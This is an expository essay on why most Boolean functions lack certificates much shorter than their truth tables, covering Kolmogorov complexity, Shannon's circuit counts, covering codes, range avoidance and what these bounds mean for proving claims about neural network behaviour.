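# Why most functions have no certificate shorter than their truth table, and what this means for neural networks

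## What a certificate of network behaviour is

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by a long series of multiplications and additions. Training sets the numbers it multiplies by, which are called weights. People who rely on a network often want more than good test results, such as a proof that it answers correctly on nearly all inputs or that it never produces some dangerous output. A certificate is a string of bits that lets a fixed procedure confirm such a statement. Counting arguments that go back to Claude Shannon and Andrey Kolmogorov show that almost every function is too irregular to have a certificate much shorter than the complete list of its answers. Trained networks are not typical functions, though, and how far this limit applies to them depends on what one wants to certify and on how much of the network's behaviour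 follows a rule.

### Truth tables

A computer stores every input as a finite string of bits, so a network that accepts inputs of bounded size is a function on a finite set. Its truth table is the complete list of its outputs, one for each possible input. For a yes/no function of n bits the list has 2^n entries of one bit each. Take a single unit that adds up three input bits and outputs 1 if the sum is at least 2:

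| Input | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the inputs always in this order, the truth table is the eight-bit string 00010111.

A truth table grows very fast as the input gets longer. A black-and-white image 28 pixels on a side has 784 bits, so a yes/no function of such images has a table of 2^784 bits. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies small transformers (the architecture behind language models) trained to name the largest of K integers between 0 and 63, a task called Max-of-K. With K = 4 there are 64^4 input sequences, about 16.8 million, and at six bits per answer the truth table takes roughly 100 million bits. Each further integer multiplies the number of entries by 64.

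### Claims, certificates and checkers

A claim is a statement about a network's behaviour that somebody wants to prove. The checker is a fixed procedure that reads the claim, the certificate and, where allowed, the network's weights, and then accepts or rejects. It must be sound, meaning that no string offered as a certificate can make it accept a false claim. A sound checker may still reject true claims, and one that rejects everything is sound but useless.

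Under this arrangement, nobody needs to trust the source of the certificate. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) gives the practical case. The programs that verify networks are large and tuned for speed, and proving them correct is usually hopeless. If such a program produces a certificate along with its verdict, only the much simpler checker has to be correct.

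*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) writes the checker as V(θ, E), where θ stands for the weights and E for an explanation of how the network works, and has it return a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy instead of a yes or no. Gross and colleagues build theirs from two parts, a computation that turns weights into a number and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights. The argument establishes soundness and is made only once, so checking a particular network means running the computation on it. However, the argument concerns real numbers while the computer uses rounded ones, and Gross and colleagues left that difference to later work.

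Claims vary in strength. An exact claim specifies the whole truth table, as in "this unit computes 00010111". A share claim requires only agreement with a target function on at least a share p of the inputs. The unit above agrees with the rule "copy the first bit" on six of the eight inputs, so a share claim with that rule as its target is true at p = 0.75 and false at p = 0.8. A never claim rules out an output on all inputs or on some region of them, as in "the unit never outputs 0 on an input that begins with 11".

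One offending input is enough to refute a false claim that a network never does something, since anybody can run the network on that input, but no single input can prove a true one. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the certificate that verifiers produce instead. For a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, the verifier assumes that an offending input exists. It then splits on a unit, treating separately the cases where the number coming into the unit is positive and where it is not. After enough splits, the remaining constraints in each case are linear equations and inequalities that contradict one another, and a short list of multipliers is enough to show the contradiction. The certificate is the tree of splits with one such list at every leaf. A contradiction often turns up before the verifier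 has split on every unit, but in the worst case m units give 2^m leaves. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), which builds on a verifier called Marabou, notes that the size of its proofs can be exponential in the number of neurons.

*A computational no-coincidence principle*, a paper from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), conjectures that some never claims have short certificates if the checker is allowed to be slightly unsound. The conjecture concerns reversible circuits on 3n bits, in which no two inputs share an output, and the claim that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. This claim is almost certainly false for a random circuit, because 2^(2n) inputs end in n zeros and each has about one chance in 2^n of producing an output that does too, so we expect about 2^n violations. ARC conjectures that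 there is a fast checker that accepts some certificate, of length polynomial in the circuit's size, whenever the claim is true, and accepts no string for 99% of random circuits. For the remaining 1%, the checker might accept a string even though the claim is false, which a sound checker would never do.

### Certificate length and checking cost

Certificate length is the number of bits in the certificate, and checking time is the number of computing steps the checker takes. An empty certificate can still require an enormous checking time. A checker given only the weights and an empty certificate can run the network on every input in question and compare each answer with the right one. This exhaustive check, or brute-force proof, is sound and settles exact, share and never claims. For the Max-of-4 transformers it takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations, which Gross says in the interview *Jason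 Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* run in a minute or so. For Max-of-20, checking the same empty certificate would take about 2^148 operations, which Gross and colleagues put at 2^70 times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3.

A long certificate cannot be checked in a few steps if the checker reads all of it, because reading takes at least one step per bit. The phrase "proof length" causes confusion, however. Gross and colleagues use it for the length of the computation trace with every arithmetic step written down, and they allow any proof system in which checking time grows in proportion to length. Their "length" therefore measures checking time, so an exhaustive check counts as a very long proof even though the checker is given no certificate.

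Neither quantity includes the work of finding the certificate. Gross said in the interview with Filan that a compact proof is one that is quick to check, and that time spent studying the network, or training a second model to help explain it, does not count.

A claim about the share of inputs a network gets right can be proved by a partial version of the exhaustive check. If the network is right on every input in a tested half, its accuracy is at least 50%. The guaranteed accuracy rises linearly with the number of inputs tested, up to the true accuracy, and Gross treats this line as the baseline for a proof that uses no understanding of the network. The proofs about Max-of-K transformers were attempts to beat this baseline, and several did.

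### Short compared with what?

Some researchers judge the size of an explanation against the number of parameters in the network. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* starts from the hope that explanations have fewer parameters than the models they explain. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* allows a little more, roughly a trillion parameters of explanation for a trillion-parameter network, plus another n bits of advice for a very specific question that takes n bits to pick out. This measure suits an explanation that grows alongside the network during training and is then used for many questions.

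The other standard of comparison is the trace of running the network on all the data. Both standards came up in an online exchange. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq argued that it was premature to worry about the trade-off between an explanation's completeness and its length, because nobody yet had even a rough idea of how a language model manages to talk. Bushnaq compared this to trying to understand a Toyota Corolla without knowing the principle of the combustion engine, which a blueprint of every plate and cable would not supply. A reply objected that the length of the blueprint, meaning the list of weights, was the wrong length to worry about. The weights already determine every answer, but a person who has them may still have no idea whether a claim about the network is true. Finding out by brute force means running the network on every data point, and an explanation is useful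 because it saves that work.

The same explanation can fail by one yardstick and succeed by the other. A Max-of-4 transformer with the dimensions that Gross and colleagues report has about 8,300 weights. An explanation made of 20,000 numbers would be longer than the network, so it would fail by the first yardstick. But if it let a checker confirm the network's accuracy in a million steps, it would succeed by the second, because the exhaustive check takes more than a hundred million times as many. Length matters more to someone who has to store or transmit certificates, and checking time matters more to someone who has to run the checker.

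Another option is to count only the parts of the network used on a given input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) splits the weights into components and looks for the split that gives the shortest description of the components active on each data point. A very large network can be simple by this measure if it uses few components on any given input.

### Why anyone opens the network

A checker often can't read a network's weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) found that recent audits had relied mainly on black-box access, which lets an auditor only query a system and observe its outputs. Such access makes it very hard to verify a claim that a network never behaves in a certain way.

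Suppose the claim is that a network outputs 0 on all N inputs, and a deterministic checker with some certificate accepts after querying fewer than N of them and getting 0 each time. Then there is some input x that it did not query. Consider a second network that outputs 1 on x and 0 everywhere else. Given the same certificate, the checker makes the same queries to this network, because it is deterministic and each answer is the same as before, so it accepts again. The claim is false for the second network, so the checker is not sound. A sound deterministic checker must therefore query all N inputs before accepting, whatever certificate it has.

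This argument holds even for a function as simple as "always 0", and it doesn't depend on counting functions. The same substitution works against an exact claim for any target function, because if the checker leaves one input unqueried, the network's answer there could be wrong. For a share claim, the checker must see correct answers on a share p of the inputs, because the network might be wrong on all the others. The number of queries therefore grows linearly with p, as in the partial exhaustive check, and no deterministic checker can use fewer without the weights.

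*Quantum Lower Bounds by Polynomials* (Beals, Buhrman and colleagues) studies the same problem in the form of deciding whether any of N hidden bits is 1. In that paper, a "certificate" is a set of revealed bits, not a string supplied from outside. It has size 1 if some bit is 1, and size N if all are 0. Randomness helps only a little. A randomised algorithm with a bounded probability of error still needs a number of queries proportional to N. For example, if there is a single bad input, checking a random half of the inputs misses it half the time. A quantum computer can solve the problem with about √N queries if it may sometimes err, but needs all N if it may not.

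Once the checker can read the weights, the argument fails, because the second network has different weights from the first. Suppose the weights of the final layer are all zero, the constant added at the end is −1, and the network answers 1 only when the final sum is positive. A checker can read those few numbers and accept "always 0" without any queries. Most networks are harder to check. Beals and colleagues point out that lower bounds for black boxes do not carry over to circuits one can read, but also that for circuits in general they knew of no method much better than querying. A proof that no such method exists would settle P versus NP, which is still open. Reading the weights may therefore make a fast check possible, but no theorem guarantees it.

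Inferring a network's behaviour from its learned algorithm is valuable when the outputs of concern are rare and catastrophic. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* argues that this approach, unlike black-box testing, does not require a catastrophe to appear in the samples first.

### Kolmogorov complexity

A black-box checker has to make N queries for the simplest exact claim and for the most intricate one. When a checker may read a description of the function, it matters how short a description the function has. The standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given string. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, writes it as

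C_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

where U is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and |p| is the length of the program p. For a function, x is the truth table. It makes little difference whether one asks for a program that prints the whole table or one that computes single answers on demand. A short loop turns the second into the first, and a lookup turns the first into the second, so for a given n the two lengths differ by at most a constant.

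Counting digit frequencies reveals no pattern in the first ten billion digits of π, which take up forty billion bits at four bits per digit. But a one-line program can generate them from the series 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − …). The shortest program for any string x is never longer than |x| bits plus a constant, because "print x" is always a program for it.

The definition depends on U, so another programming language would give different lengths, but the difference is bounded. Let q be the shortest LISP program for x. Putting a LISP interpreter written in Python in front of q gives a Python program for x. The shortest Python program is therefore longer than q by at most the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. The same argument works in the other direction. This result, that changing the language changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, is called the invariance theorem.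 Kolmogorov expected the estimates from reasonable languages to agree to within hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, according to a passage quoted in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008). An uncertainty of a few hundred bits makes it pointless to ask how complex the eight-bit table 00010111 is, but it hardly matters for a function of 30 input bits, whose table has about a billion bits.

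No program computes C(x) for every x. If one did, a second program could use it to find and print the first string of complexity above B. The second program would need only a constant number of bits, plus a small multiple of log B to write down B. For large B this total is less than B, so the printed string would have complexity below B, which is a contradiction. An upper bound on a string's complexity is easy to prove by giving one program that prints the string. Proving that a particular long string has no short program is in general impossible. Mathematicians know that most strings are incompressible, meaning that they have no description appreciably shorter than themselves, only by counting the short programs.

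## Counting functions against certificates

If a certificate determines a function's whole truth table, no other function can have the same certificate. There are far more functions than short strings, so most functions have no short certificate. This holds for every checker, however long it runs.

### The count

Each of the 2^n entries in a truth table can independently be 0 or 1, so there are 2^(2^n) yes/no functions of n bits. Jukna (2012), in the textbook chapter *Our Adversary*, calls this number doubly exponential. It is 256 for three input bits, 65,536 for four and more than four billion for five.

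There are far fewer short strings. There is one empty string, two strings of one bit, four of two bits, and so on up to 2^(L−1) strings of L − 1 bits, for a total of 2^L − 1 strings shorter than L bits.

Suppose that a certificate fixes the whole table, so that only one function fits any string the checker accepts. Then at most 2^L − 1 functions have a certificate shorter than L bits. Put L = 2^n − c and divide by the number of functions:

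(2^(2^n − c) − 1) / 2^(2^n) < 2^(−c).

Fewer than one function in 2^c therefore has a certificate shorter than 2^n − c bits.

For n = 4, the table has 16 bits, and at most 4,095 of the 65,536 functions (6.2%) have a certificate shorter than 12 bits. For n = 10, the table has 1,024 bits, and fewer than one function in 1,000 has a certificate shorter than 1,014 bits. For n = 16, the table has 65,536 bits, and fewer than one function in 2^32,768 has a certificate less than half that long. No function needs a certificate longer than 2^n bits, because the table can serve as the certificate.

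The count covers everything the checker reads that depends on the function. This includes the truth table if the claim contains it, and a network's weights if the checker reads them.

If a fixed procedure decides whether a string and a table belong together, a program that contains the string can go through all 2^(2^n) tables in order and print the first one that passes. For n = 16 this program would never finish in practice, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. A short certificate that determines the table is therefore always a short description of it, apart from the extra bits needed to write down n and the procedure.

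The checker has to be fixed before the functions are counted. Otherwise, someone could pick any function, build it into the checker and represent it with a single bit. Every checker has the same small number of short strings available as certificates.

### Shannon's version for circuits

In 1949, Claude Shannon published a count of this kind for circuits instead of strings. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates, each of which applies a simple operation such as AND, OR or NOT to one or two bits from the input or from earlier gates. The circuit's size is its number of gates.

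*Tight Bounds for Circuits and Counting Arguments* (Rao, 2018) gives the simplest version of the count. In a circuit of size s, a gate has one of three operations and takes its two bits from s possible places, which allows 3s² choices. Each position may instead hold one of the n input bits, which brings the total to at most 4s² choices per position and (4s²)^s circuits. This is less than 2^(3s log s), with the logarithm to base 2. For s = 2^n/(3n), the exponent is below 2^n, so there are fewer circuits than the 2^(2^n) functions, and some function has no circuit of that size. For s = 2^n/(4n), the circuits can compute at most a 2^(−2^n/4) share of the functions.

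Beame (2008), in *Circuit Size versus Uniform Complexity*, sharpens the bound by noticing that this method counts every circuit many times. Renumbering the gates changes the description but not the function, and s gates have s! numberings. Dividing the count by s! leaves at most (64es)^(s+1) functions when each gate can be any of the 16 operations on two bits, where e is about 2.718. This raises the threshold to nearly 2^n/n gates. For n = 16, circuits of 3,300 gates compute at most about 2^63,151 of the 2^65,536 functions, or fewer than one in 2^2,000.

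Oleg Lupanov proved that 2^n/n gates, plus a lower-order term, are also enough for every function. Rao describes a simpler construction that comes within a constant factor of this. It starts from the rule "if the first bit is 1, apply one function to the remaining bits, and otherwise apply another", which takes three gates. Applying the rule repeatedly to all 16 bits gives a circuit of 131,069 gates, about twice the number of entries in the table.

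The circuit saves gates by branching on only the first 13 bits. This gives 8,192 cases, each of which needs a function of the last three bits. Only 256 such functions exist, so many cases need the same one. The circuit builds each function once, with no more than 13 gates, and connects every case to the one it needs. This takes 3,328 gates for the small functions and 24,573 for the branching, or 27,901 in total. For general n, the branching stops when about log n − 1 bits remain. There are then about 2 · 2^n/n cases, and the number of gates in the small functions is negligible by comparison.

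Lupanov's upper bound and Beame's lower bound agree to leading order, so a randomly chosen function is almost as hard as the hardest function. In *Really Hard Functions*, Williams (2016) cites a tighter estimate by Frandsen and Miltersen, who showed in 2005 that the hardest function needs at most about (2^n/n)(1 + 3(log n)/n) gates.

### Why 2^n/n gates make 2^n bits

A circuit of 27,901 gates does not compress a table of 65,536 bits or contradict the first count, because describing a gate takes more than one bit. In the circuit above, each of the 8,192 cases connects to one of 256 small functions, and specifying which one takes eight bits. These connections alone therefore take 8,192 × 8 = 65,536 bits to describe. Those bits are the truth table, because the eight bits that specify a function of three bits are its eight outputs.

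The same happens in general. In a circuit of about 2^n/n gates, each gate has two sources, and naming each source takes nearly n bits. The gates can be numbered in any order, which saves nearly n bits per gate and accounts for the s! in Beame's count. That leaves about n bits per gate, or about 2^n bits for the whole circuit. As Williams notes, a circuit of this size still takes on the order of 2^n bits to write down.

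### Separate hints for separate inputs

So far one string has had to account for all inputs at once, but the checker can instead get a separate hint for each input. For example, it appears hard to tell whether a large crowd contains a group of a given size who all know one another, but a yes is easy to confirm once somebody names the group. A nondeterministic circuit takes such a hint as extra input bits alongside the input x. The function's value at x is 1 exactly when some setting of the hint bits makes the circuit output 1. No hint can make the circuit output 1 when the function's value is 0, so the hints can come from an untrusted source.

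Hints can make a particular function much easier to compute, but they do not help with most functions. A nondeterministic circuit's value at x depends only on whether a suitable hint exists, so the circuit alone determines the function, even though the hint may change with x. Two different functions therefore cannot share a circuit, and counting the circuits is enough to show that most functions need large ones.

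The count treats hint bits as additional inputs. A circuit of s gates has 2s gate inputs, so it can use at most 2s hint bits. With n = 16 and 2,000 gates, each gate computes one of 16 operations and takes its two bits from at most 2,000 gates, 16 input bits and 4,000 hint bits. There are fewer than 2^58,300 such circuits but 2^65,536 functions of 16 bits, so more than 99.9% of these functions need over 2,000 gates even with perfect hints. For general n, the number of circuits is 2^(O(s log s)) with or without hints, so the required size is still 2^n/n up to a constant factor.

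More powerful gates don't help either if they are fixed in advance. Chen, Li and Liang (2024), in *Maximum Circuit Lower Bounds for Exponential-time Arthur Merlin*, apply Shannon's count to circuits with oracle gates, which answer a fixed hard question in one step. One of their examples is whether a given number has a divisor between 2 and a given bound. They measure circuit size in wires because an oracle gate can have many inputs. There are far fewer ways to connect the wires than there are functions, whatever the gates compute.

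### When many functions share a certificate

The argument so far assumes that the certificate determines the full table, and it fails without this assumption. For example, when n = 16, the claim "this function is not constant" is true of all but two of the 2^65,536 functions, and nearly all of those are incompressible. Yet every non-constant function has a 16-bit certificate for this claim, which gives an input where the function's value differs from its value on the all-zeros input. The checker evaluates the function on those two inputs and compares the results.

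The step "no two functions share a certificate" fails here, because each of these 16-bit strings works for exactly half of all functions. More generally, suppose a claim is true of M functions and no certificate works for more than K of them. Covering all M functions takes at least M/K certificates, so some function needs a certificate of about log2(M/K) bits. If a certificate determines the whole truth table, K is 1 and M is 2^(2^n), so the bound is again 2^n bits. For the claim "not constant", M/K is about 2, so the bound is one bit. Claims that allow some errors have bounds between these two, which the next section derives.

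The formula also gives no useful bound when M is 1. Only one function satisfies "the output is always 0", so the bound is zero bits, although a black-box checker has to query every input before it can accept. The same is true of "this network adds two 32-bit numbers correctly", where the truth table is enormous but can be described in a few words. A proof that a particular network matches that table may be long or slow to check, but counting functions gives no reason to expect either.

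### The proof names no hard function

Shannon's argument shows that most functions are hard, but it doesn't produce one. Flipping a coin 65,536 times gives a truth table that almost certainly needs a circuit of more than 3,300 gates. Williams asks how anyone could certify that this particular table is hard. The direct way would be to list, for every circuit of 3,300 gates, an input on which it gives the wrong answer. Such a list would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

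For some functions, a procedure can replace the list. *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026) treats a lower bound as the problem of finding, for any given circuit too small to compute f, an input where the circuit and f disagree. The paper shows how to make some known bounds constructive in this sense, including one for XOR, the function that outputs 1 when the number of 1s in the input is odd. However, these bounds are far smaller than 2^n/n.

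A hard function is easy to define if computing time is unlimited. Williams gives an algorithm that finds the smallest circuit for every truth table by trial and error and keeps a table whose smallest circuit is as large as possible. This takes about 2^(O(2^n)) steps but only on the order of 2^n bits of memory. The resulting function has tiny Kolmogorov complexity despite its maximal circuit size, because the algorithm is a short program for it.

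Needing large circuits is therefore a different property from being incompressible, though most functions have both. A function that somebody can define in a paragraph always has a short program, so it is not incompressible. But one can still hope to find an explicit function that provably needs large circuits. "Explicit" usually means that the function is in the class NP, where every yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly.

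### Explicit lower bounds in late 2026

For decades the best lower bounds for explicit functions were small multiples of n. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) gives the record as about 3.1n gates, which Li and Yang proved in 2022, and mentions a recent preprint by Mishra and Santhanam that reaches 3.5n. In April 2026, *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* reported that no explicit function in NP was yet known to require even 10n gates. For n = 16, 3.1n is about 50 gates, whereas most functions need more than 3,300.

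On 24 November 2026, an OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication gave the first bound that grows faster than every multiple of n. The bound is for element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all the numbers in a list are different. In the form that Jukna describes, the input is m numbers of 2 log m bits each, so a 16-bit input holds four 4-bit numbers. The bound is about n(log n)^η gates for some constant η greater than 0, but the proof doesn't give the value of η.

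OpenAI's paper did not draw attention to the result. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams, who wrote the notes above, noticed it while reading the proof. OpenAI had used the proof checker Lean to verify a version for tensor networks, a different model of computation. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) supplied the missing step for Boolean circuits, also in Lean. It proves that a circuit of s gates on n input bits translates into a tensor network of at most n + 3s + 2 vertices, so a lower bound for the networks carries over to circuits.

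Element distinctness is much easier than a typical function. Comparing every pair of numbers solves it with a polynomial number of gates, and Go Check Yourself built such a circuit, of size at most 4n². Therefore, no proof could raise the lower bound for element distinctness close to 2^n/n.

A larger lower bound from the same week applies to a weaker kind of circuit. The permanent of an n-by-n grid of numbers is the sum, over every way of choosing one entry from each row and each column, of the product of the chosen entries. Lance Fortnow's post *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains Anthropic's proof that the permanent needs algebraic circuits of size 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))), which grows faster than any polynomial. Algebraic circuits can only add and multiply. The theorem implies no lower bound for Boolean circuits, which can manipulate the individual bits of the numbers and might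 need far fewer gates.

A proof that some function in NP needs more than polynomially many gates would show that P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, took a series of new lower bounds as a sign that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off, while Fortnow considers the question far out of reach for both people and machines. A superpolynomial bound could still be much smaller than 2^n/n.

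### Range avoidance

Complexity theorists have formalized the gap between counting and constructing as a computational problem called range avoidance. The input is a circuit that maps n bits to more than n bits. There are more output strings than inputs, so the circuit can't produce them all, and the task is to find one it never produces.

Finding a hard function is a special case of range avoidance. A circuit of 2,000 gates on 16 input bits takes about 52,000 bits to describe, at four bits for each gate's operation and 11 for each of its two sources. A map can take such a description and write out the circuit's 65,536-bit truth table. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) points out that the outputs of this map are exactly the tables of functions with circuits of that size or smaller. A 65,536-bit string that the map never outputs is therefore the table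 of a function that needs more gates, so proving a circuit lower bound amounts to solving range avoidance for this map.

A random guess solves range avoidance at least half the time, even when the circuit's output is only one bit longer than its input. Yet Ghentiyala, Li and Stephens-Davidowitz (2025), in *Range avoidance, Arthur-Merlin, and TFNP*, report a widespread belief that no fast deterministic algorithm solves it for every circuit. They also prove that if the problem were NP-hard, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. NP-hardness is therefore unlikely, since most researchers believe the complexity classes in that hierarchy are distinct. Special cases may be easier. Researchers widely expect that a fast algorithm exists for one of them, constructing hard truth tables, though nobody has found one.

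The problem is hard partly because solutions are hard to recognise. A single input that produces a string proves that the string is in the range, but proving that it is not in the range means ruling out every input. Deciding whether a string is outside the range is coNP-complete, so a fast method for it would imply P = NP.

Ghentiyala and colleagues got around this with a powerful helper that the checker does not trust. If the checker knows roughly what share of all strings lies in the range, it can draw a large batch of random strings and ask the helper for an input that produces each one, wherever such an input exists. If the helper returns clearly fewer inputs than expected, the checker stops. Otherwise it picks a random string for which it got no input. The helper can't fake an input and can withhold only a few before the checker stops, so the chosen string is very probably outside the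 range. A larger batch reduces the chance of error but never eliminates it.

Work on range avoidance has produced explicit functions of nearly maximal circuit size, but only in classes far larger than NP. In 1982 Ravi Kannan found functions that need circuits of maximum size among those computable in exponential time with three alternating layers of "there exists" and "for all". According to Chen and colleagues, Chen, Hirahara and Ren, and then Li, reduced this to two layers and below in 2024, using new algorithms for range avoidance. *Near-Maximum Circuit Lower Bounds for Exponential Time with Merlin-Arthur Queries* (2026) uses the same approach to prove a bound for another exponential-time class. For functions in NP, the best proven bounds are still exponentially smaller than the 2^n/n that counting guarantees for most functions.

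## Certificates that may be wrong on some inputs

Most claims people want to certify about a network allow some errors. Suppose a certificate may get up to a fraction ε of the entries in a function's truth table wrong. Each certificate then describes one complete table, and the checker may accept it for any function that differs from that table on at most ε · 2^n inputs. Many functions can share a certificate, so fewer certificates are needed.

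### The count with an error share

Write N for 2^n, the number of entries in the table. A given table has N neighbours that differ from it in one entry, N(N − 1)/2 that differ in two, and so on. All the tables within r changes of it, together with the table itself, form what coding theorists call a Hamming ball of radius r. For r = εN, with ε at most 1/2, the ball contains at most 2^(H(ε)·N) tables, where

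H(ε) = −ε log ε − (1 − ε) log(1 − ε)

is the binary entropy, with logarithms to base 2. It is 0 when ε is 0 and rises to 1 when ε is 1/2. For long tables the ball is very nearly as large as this limit.

The previous section showed that a claim true of M functions needs about log2(M/K) bits if no certificate works for more than K of them. Here M is 2^N and K is 2^(H(ε)·N), so a random function needs about

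(1 − H(ε)) · 2^n bits.

Fewer than one function in 2^c has a certificate more than c bits shorter than that.

| Errors allowed | Share of the table needed | Bits needed for n = 16 | Share needed by listing and guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 65,536 | 100% |
| 1% | 92% | 60,200 | 98% |
| 5% | 71% | 46,800 | 90% |
| 10% | 53% | 34,800 | 80% |
| 25% | 19% | 12,400 | 50% |

The last column is for a cruder method, which lists part of the table and answers 0 or 1 for all the rest, whichever is right more often. That answer is wrong on at most half of the unlisted entries, so this method has to list a share 1 − 2ε of the table.

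Allowing a certificate to be wrong on 1% of inputs shortens it by 8%. For n = 16, that saves about 5,300 bits for 655 wrong entries, or eight bits per error. Each error saves more than one bit because the errors can be in any entries, so a good code can use one table to represent a great many others.

The length still grows in proportion to 2^n for any fixed ε below 1/2. A random function of 30 bits needs a certificate of about 200 million bits even if a quarter of the answers may be wrong. At ε = 1/2 the length drops to a single bit, because one of the two constant functions is right on at least half of the inputs.

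All this applies to functions drawn at random, whose answers the certificate has to supply. The functions that satisfy the claim "this network adds correctly on 99% of inputs" all lie in one ball around the table for addition, so M and K are equal and the count gives zero bits, as it did for exact addition.

### Codes that reach the bound

The count gives a minimum number of certificates. Covering every table might take far more, because the balls might overlap heavily. A set of tables is called a covering code of radius r if every table is at most r changes away from some table in the set.

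For eight-bit tables with one error allowed, each ball contains nine tables, so covering all 256 takes at least 29 balls. 32 balls are enough, using the Hamming code for the first seven entries. This code is a set of 16 seven-bit strings such that every seven-bit string is within one change of exactly one of them. (Each covers itself and seven neighbours, and 16 × 8 = 128, the number of seven-bit strings.) The eighth entry is copied unchanged, which gives 32 tables, so five bits can specify one. The three-input unit from the first section has the table 00010111, and the nearest table in the code is 00011111, which is wrong only on the input 100.

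Perfect arrangements like the Hamming code are rare, but for large tables a random choice does almost as well. Let V be the number of tables in a ball, and pick m tables at random as centers. The chance that none of the m balls contains a given table is at most e^(−mV/2^N), which is e^(−N) when m = N · 2^N/V. Since there are 2^N tables, the expected number left uncovered is at most (2/e)^N, which is far below one, so some choice of m centers covers every table. Naming one of these centers takes N − log V + n bits, only n more than the lower bound.

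The checker has to know the code. A fixed procedure could search for the first code that works, which adds nothing to the certificate's length but would never finish in practice. Potukuchi and Zhang (2019), in *Improved efficiency for covering codes matching the sphere-covering bound*, show how to avoid most of that search. They split a long string into blocks and cover each block with a short code. Errors in separate blocks add up, so the whole code is good if nearly all the short ones are. For a table of 2^n bits, their codes have the ideal length but an error share that exceeds the target by roughly 1/n, compared with about 1/√n for the older construction.

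### A theorem about explanations that is too strong

Shrisha Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, applies the same kind of count to explanations of AI systems. (This is not the Rao whose circuit counts appear in the previous section.) The paper defines an explanation as a second, simpler function that approximates the model, and measures its length by its Kolmogorov complexity. Theorem 2.21 states that, for a random yes/no function of n bits, with probability at least 1 − 2^(−n), every explanation of up to about 2^n − n bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs.

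The theorem is false. If it were true, an explanation of a random function would be nearly worthless until it was almost as long as the truth table. But for any function, an explanation can list three quarters of the table and use one more bit to give the more common output on the remaining quarter. That output is wrong on at most half of the quarter, so the explanation is wrong on at most one eighth of all inputs. It takes about 0.75 · 2^n bits, well below 2^n − n.

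The proof begins correctly. It fixes one explanation and uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of coin flips strays from its average, to show that a random function agrees with the explanation on three quarters of the inputs with probability at most e^(−2^n/8). It then applies the union bound, which multiplies this probability by the number of explanations of at most k bits. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) of those, so the product is below

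2^(k+1) · 2^(−0.18·2^n),

since e^(−1/8) is about 2^(−0.18). This is small only while k stays below about 0.18 · 2^n. Rao puts in k = 2^n − n and asserts that the second factor still wins, when in fact the product is about 2^(0.82·2^n). For n = 10 the "probability" comes out at no more than 2^830, which is no limit at all.

The proof works when k is at most 0.18 · 2^n. Using the exact size of the balls extends the result to 0.19 · 2^n, the figure in the table above. Covering codes show that the result fails for larger k.

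The paper's complexity gap theorem is correct. An explanation g whose complexity is clearly below that of the model f must differ from f on at least one input. If the two agreed everywhere, they would be the same function, and a short program for g would also be a short program for f. But the theorem guarantees only one such input. A function that outputs 1 on a single randomly chosen input and 0 elsewhere is more complex than "always 0" by about n bits, and the two differ on only one of the 2^n inputs.

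Several other results are sound if error means the worst error on any input. By that measure, a perfect explanation must be as complex as the model, and any shorter one has an error at least as large as the smallest possible change to one output. For yes/no functions, this means only that at least one answer is wrong. Rao extends the claim to average error, but the extension fails when some inputs never occur. A model may be highly irregular on inputs of probability zero and follow a short rule on all the others, in which case the short rule has an average error of zero.

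The paper also treats functions of d real numbers whose output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. To explain such a function to within δ, one can divide the input space into a grid and record one value per cell, which takes on the order of (L/δ)^d · log(L/δ) bits for a fixed d. This upper bound is correct, but Rao also uses it to argue that models with many inputs are hard to explain, which an upper bound can't show. A matching lower bound is claimed for every such function, but it fails for constant functions, which a short program can reproduce exactly. According to another theorem, explanations valid only near one input need just log(Lr/δ) bits, where r is the size of the neighbourhood. The proof describes a program that looks up the right value for each small region, but the bit count leaves out the storage for those values.

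Rao concludes from these results that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. The corrected count supports this for systems that behave like random functions, but it gives no reason to think that capable systems must behave that way.

### Lopsided tables

So far the typical table has had about as many ones as zeros, but many functions of practical interest give one answer far more often than the other. A network that flags a rare kind of input is an example. If a share p of the entries are ones, a certificate can give the number of ones and then the table's position in an ordered list of all tables with that number of ones. The list has at most 2^(H(p) · 2^n) members, where H is the binary entropy, so specifying the table exactly takes about H(p) · 2^n bits. *Thermodynamics as Combinatorics* (2022) states the same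 limit as a lemma, which bounds the Kolmogorov complexity of a long string by H(p) per bit. By the usual counting argument, nearly all tables with this share of ones need about this many bits.

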